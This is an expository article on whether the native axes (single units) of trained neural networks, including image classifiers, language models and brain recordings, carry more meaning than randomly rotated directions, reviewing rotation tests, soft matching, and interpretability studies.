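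Such a unit can still serve to rescale the other coordinates. Normalisation divides the whole vector by its root-mean-square value, so one very large coordinate makes all the others smaller. An entry of 100 among 1,279 entries of typical size 1 raises the root-mean-square value to about 3 and shrinks the other entries to about a third of their size. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers use outliers for this rescaling. When the researchers added a component that could rescale the vector directly, the vector's values stayed small throughout training.

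The large component would have the same effect in any direction, because rotation does not change the root-mean-square value. The need for rescaling can therefore explain why a network has a large component, while Adam helps explain why it lies along a native axis. The kurtosis test would miss the same component if it were spread evenly over many units.

The privileged axes of activation functions may not be interpretable either. Bird examined a few of these axes by hand in a network trained on small photographs. One axis separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, perhaps because it responded to sky and water, but others didn't separate the categories in this way. Superposition can also make the units of a ReLU layer polysemantic, no matter how strongly ReLU favours their axes.

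## Testing whether single units mean more than random directions

Researchers can test whether a trained network's native axes are special by rotating its activations at random and repeating the analysis. This comparison is needed because random directions might be just as easy to label as single units. The rotation preserves all distances and angles, so if single coordinates become less meaningful, their original meaning must have depended on the native axes and not only on the geometry.

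### How the test works

In the four-word code, unit 1 encodes gender and unit 2 encodes number, so each feature has a correlation of 1 with one unit. After the 53-degree rotation, gender correlates best with the new unit 2, at 0.8. Number correlates best with the new unit 1, also at 0.8 ignoring the sign. The average score falls from 1 to 0.8.

The native axes can be partly aligned with the features. This code scores 0.90 on average over all rotations. If training had left the native axes 20 degrees away from the features, they would score 0.94, which is better than the average for random axes but worse than the best axes.

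Random axes can also score well above zero in large networks, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. If one direction accounts for a tenth of the total variance, a typical random axis has a correlation of about √0.1, or 0.3, with it, regardless of the number of dimensions. A unit's score is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of rotated axes for comparison.

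### Two early results for image networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated each unit of a hidden layer, and the images with the largest projections onto random directions in that layer. They did this for a network that recognised handwritten digits and another that recognised photographs, using images from outside the training set. The researchers judged by eye that the images for a random direction shared a theme about as often as those for a unit. They concluded that single units were no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

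Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used a large set of images in which people had marked the pixels that showed each of more than 1,000 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they found the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these regions with each concept's:

overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

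A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 0.04. Gradually rotating a layer of a scene-recognition network steadily reduced the number of concepts with a detector, and a full random rotation left most of those concepts without one.

The two designs could give different results even for the same network. Szegedy and colleagues accepted any theme they could see in the few images that activated a direction most strongly, while Bau and colleagues required a match with one particular concept. For example, if a direction mixes "dog" and "grass", its top few images might all show dogs on grass, which looks like a clear theme. But across the whole collection, the direction would also respond to dogs indoors and to empty lawns, so it would overlap poorly with either concept.

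The second design can miss meanings that are not on its list. But nobody chose the list to suit the native axes, so it has no obvious bias in favor of them over rotated ones. The second design therefore gives better evidence on whether single units stand for single concepts.

### Needing certain axes and sharing them

A network might work only with certain axes and still end up with different ones in each training run. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested separately whether networks need particular axes and whether different training runs produce the same ones.

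For the first, they took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the first layer's values just before its activation function, and froze that layer. They then retrained all the later layers and repeated the procedure one layer at a time. Retraining could not undo the rotations, as it could have if the axes did not matter. The error rose about as much as it did when they gave the frozen layers random weights. Rotating only one layer also raised the error, especially deep in the network.

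For the second, they trained networks from different random starting weights and paired their units to maximize the total covariance between partners. The paired units were far from identical, and making the networks up to 32 times as wide hardly improved the match. For all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Brown and colleagues concluded that the axes matter but that there is no unique set of good ones. Two networks matched much better when their first two blocks of layers were identical and frozen.

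Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, came to a more favourable conclusion about shared axes, using a rotated network as the baseline. Their method can compare networks of different sizes. Each unit in a network with N units has 1/N of the total weight and can divide it among several units in a network with M units, each of which must receive 1/M. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of the first network and unit j of the second, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight that links them, the score is

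s = largest possible sum of Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ over all i and j

For networks of equal size, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

The restriction on weights keeps a wide network from scoring as similar to every other network. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, with no correlation between them, and network Z contains copies of all six. If each unit in X and Y is matched to its most correlated unit in Z, both networks get a perfect score with Z. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5.

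Khosla and Williams compared image networks that differed in starting weights, architecture and training images. In every comparison, the score fell gradually as they rotated one network away from its native axes, in both early and late layers. The networks therefore shared their axes to some extent, even though the researchers could not recognise a meaning in most hidden units.

These two studies are compatible because they used different baselines. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with a perfect match and with untrained networks, while Khosla and Williams compared them with rotated copies of themselves. Training can make the units of two networks less alike, for instance by adding complicated features that differ between runs, and still leave them more alike than rotated axes would be.

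Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the test to brains. They found consistent axes across individuals, across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input, such as images. They also report benefits of these axes, including fewer active neurons and more efficient wiring to later stages. Artificial networks have no biological need to recognize faces or food, so the biological importance of such categories cannot be the only reason units respond to them.

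Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers to test whether the axes help a network perform its task. They rewarded some networks for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The networks rewarded for matching were more accurate, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. However, the soft-matching score depends on overall geometry as well as on axes, so the other networks may have done worse partly because the training pushed their geometry away from a good solution.

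### Twelve language models

In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues extended the test to 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers (GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia), and three are versions of Mamba, which has a different architecture. The researchers rotated the residual stream, or its equivalent in Mamba.

They compared each model with three kinds of target: the units of another model, people's brain responses and linguistic features. The matching procedure was the same for all three:

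1. On one part of the data, find the model axis that correlates most strongly with each target unit or feature, whether positively or negatively.
2. Keep these matches fixed and measure the correlations on new data.
3. Average the correlations over all target units or features.

The researchers repeated this after ten random rotations and after the best rotation that a numerical search could find. This procedure lets several target units share one axis, a weakness that Khosla and Williams criticised. The weakness matters less when comparing native and rotated axes, because a rotation does not change the number of axes.

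In the comparison between models, the researchers averaged each model's vectors over the words of 627 sentences, then matched the units of 12 other models to those of one Pythia model. One of the 12 was a second copy of that Pythia model with a different random start. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. A typical unit's best match explained roughly 7% of its variance with the native axes and 6% after rotation. The drop in correlation was small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs and averaged 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two copies of Pythia matched better, at 0.30, but their correlation fell about as much after rotation as that of the other pairs.

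Outliers in the residual stream could have made the result misleading. The researchers found that the first token, and often the last, had vectors far longer than the rest, which inflated the scores, so they left these tokens out. Consistency across the 12 models is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because four are versions of GPT-2 and three are versions of Mamba.

For the brain comparison, nine people read the same sentences in a scanner, in two experiments. Model units were compared with voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, in areas that process language. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and lowered it for every model in both. The correlations are low partly because single voxels are noisy. Even among the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at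 only 0.09 and 0.13 on average.

The linguistic features show whether the native axes are also more interpretable. Three of the five sets contain pairs of one correct and one incorrect item. They cover the endings of invented words, the grammar of sentences, and category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems"). The other two sets are people's ratings of words, for example how strongly a word relates to hearing or how pleasant it is.

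| Feature set | Native score minus random score | Models with a higher native score | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammar (12 tasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Ratings of sensory qualities | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Ratings of emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

Among the grammar tasks, the advantage seemed larger for irregular forms and agreement (such as matching a verb to a plural subject) than for purely structural rules. Features like "plural" may therefore lie somewhat closer to the native axes than other parts of grammar do.

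The best rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target, by a wide margin for the other models and the linguistic features. A rotation can turn any direction into an axis, so for a single yes-or-no feature, the best rotation works much like a linear probe. Its high score shows that the feature has a good direction but no equally good unit. One rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks at once did about as well as a separate rotation for each task. This is not very surprising, because the tasks involve only 23 features and the models have at least 768 dimensions.

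The gap was smaller for the brain data. When the researchers included all voxels in the language areas, the native axes' score was about a third of the way from the random score to the best one in both experiments. They call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

### Sparser readouts and growth during training

A feature can also be easier to read from a few native units together, even if no single unit encodes it well. De Varda and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear readout for each feature and measuring the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few units have most of the weight. In every model, the readouts were sparser on the native axes than after a random rotation. The researchers suggest that sparse readouts reduce interference between features, but did not test this.

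To find out when the advantage arises, they followed Pythia models of five sizes through 29 stages of training, with two random starts for each size. Before training, the native axes outscored rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end, the difference had grown to 0.014, with most of the increase coming late, after about 60 billion tokens. The architecture alone therefore contributes little, if anything, to the effect.

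In the four larger sizes, the match between the two copies peaked early, fell sharply and only partly recovered, while the advantage over rotated axes slowly grew. This supports the explanation above for how Brown and colleagues could find poor matches between trained image networks while Khosla and Williams found an advantage for the networks' native axes.

Theory does not yet fully explain the effect. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if two sufficiently small networks solve a sufficiently hard task, linear similarity in adjacent layers implies that their single units match. De Varda and colleagues point out that this result requires an activation function on each unit, which the residual stream lacks. They suggest that a coordinate of the stream may get its behaviour from the few hidden units that contribute most to it, and that the Adam optimizer may cause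 the contributions to be concentrated in this way.

The native axes are much closer to the best rotation in image networks and the parts of the brain that process sights and sounds than in language models, according to an account of the full 2026 study by Khosla and colleagues. One possible reason is that a language model must store grammar, meaning and context in the same vector, which leaves less room for each feature to have its own axis.

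### Are separately trained models random rotations of each other?

An earlier study seems to contradict these findings. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random starts and concluded that their residual streams differ by an essentially random rotation. If that were exactly true, the native axes of one model would match those of another no better than random axes would.

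McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's vectors and applied it to another's. In most layers, the reconstruction was worse than guessing the average vector. McCann then found the rotation that best aligned the two models' vectors. After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance, so the models had similar geometry in different coordinates.

To judge whether R was random, McCann measured its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every axis in place. For a rotation in n dimensions,

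|R − I|² = 2n − 2 × (sum of R's diagonal entries)

The diagonal entries of a random rotation add up to roughly zero, so in 512 dimensions the distance should be √1024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99.

The units could still match despite this result, because their order is arbitrary. If two models had exactly the same units in a different random order, R would only reorder the axes. Almost all its diagonal entries would be zero, and the distance would again be about 32. McCann's second test, which compares the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations, has the same weakness, because the eigenvalues of a random reordering are also spread almost evenly.

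The distance between R and the nearest reordering of the axes is a more relevant check. McCann found a distance of 29.6 and attributed the difference from 32 to the search, since the best of many reorderings is always somewhat closer than a typical one. By the same formula, a distance of 29.6 means the entries of R linking matched units average 0.144. In a random rotation of this size, even the largest entry in each row averages only about 0.135, so the units may match slightly better than chance. But if the search could also flip signs, chance alone could produce nearly the same average.

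A small but consistent advantage for the native axes is therefore compatible with McCann's measurements, which show that one model's coordinates can't be used in another without first aligning them. De Varda and colleagues found the best partner for each unit and each rotated axis, then measured whether the units matched better. Their training comparison included Pythia models of the same size. Their result conflicts only with the claim that R is exactly random, which is still a good enough approximation for transferring an autoencoder.

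Another of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Autoencoders trained separately on two of the models had directions with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9, even without alignment. A random rotation should have made these directions nearly perpendicular. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their directions moved little during training, in which case we can learn little about the models from the similarity.

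The distance from the identity is more informative within a single training run, where every unit stays in the same position. McCann measured a distance of 16.8 between an early and a late stage of a Pythia model. This implies an average diagonal entry of about 0.72, so the axes drifted but largely kept their earlier roles. The comparison covers only one layer of one model.

### Circuits made of neurons

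The case for single units is stronger inside a transformer's layers. Each layer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which applies an activation function to each hidden unit separately and so gives the hidden units privileged axes. Researchers use these units, or directions from sparse autoencoders, to trace circuits, the sets of components and connections that produce a particular output.

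*Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis* (Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits traced through MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, as de Varda and colleagues report. Many researchers had expected neuron circuits to be too large to understand, because single neurons are often polysemantic. Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) argues that researchers should study neurons and circuits directly because they are already interpretable.

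A sparse circuit can include neurons that have more than one meaning. For example, a small circuit for French could depend on a neuron that responds to both French text and legal terms. These results also may not extend to the residual stream, whose coordinates have only the modest advantage described above.

### When to analyse single units

An MLP's neurons are a natural place to start when explaining how it computes something, because their axes are privileged. But searching through single units is a poor way to test whether a model represents a feature at all, since the best rotation scored far higher than the native axes on every set of linguistic features.

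Someone who labels a coordinate of the residual stream should compare it with rotated axes, searching both sets equally thoroughly. If the best of 768 units has a correlation of 0.4 with "plural", it should be compared with the best of 768 rotated axes, using words that neither search used. Otherwise, a unit could seem special even though any set of axes would contain one that correlates as strongly.

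Many common methods for comparing networks use only distances or dot products, which rotation does not change, so they score a network and its rotated copy as a perfect match. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with the first layer of an image classifier, where many units detect edges. After a random rotation, hardly any edge detectors remain, but these methods do not detect the difference.

The choice of comparison method can also affect conclusions about the brain. Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with three visual pathways in the human brain, only one of which is traditionally associated with recognising objects. When they used linear regression to predict brain activity, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) and transformers did about equally well, and the networks ranked similarly for all three pathways. With soft matching,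 the networks were most similar to the object-recognition pathway, as neuroscientists would expect for networks trained to recognise objects, and the convolutional networks matched that pathway better than the transformers did.

The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. In the larger Pythia models, the two copies' overall geometry kept growing more similar during training, while the match between their units peaked early and then fell.
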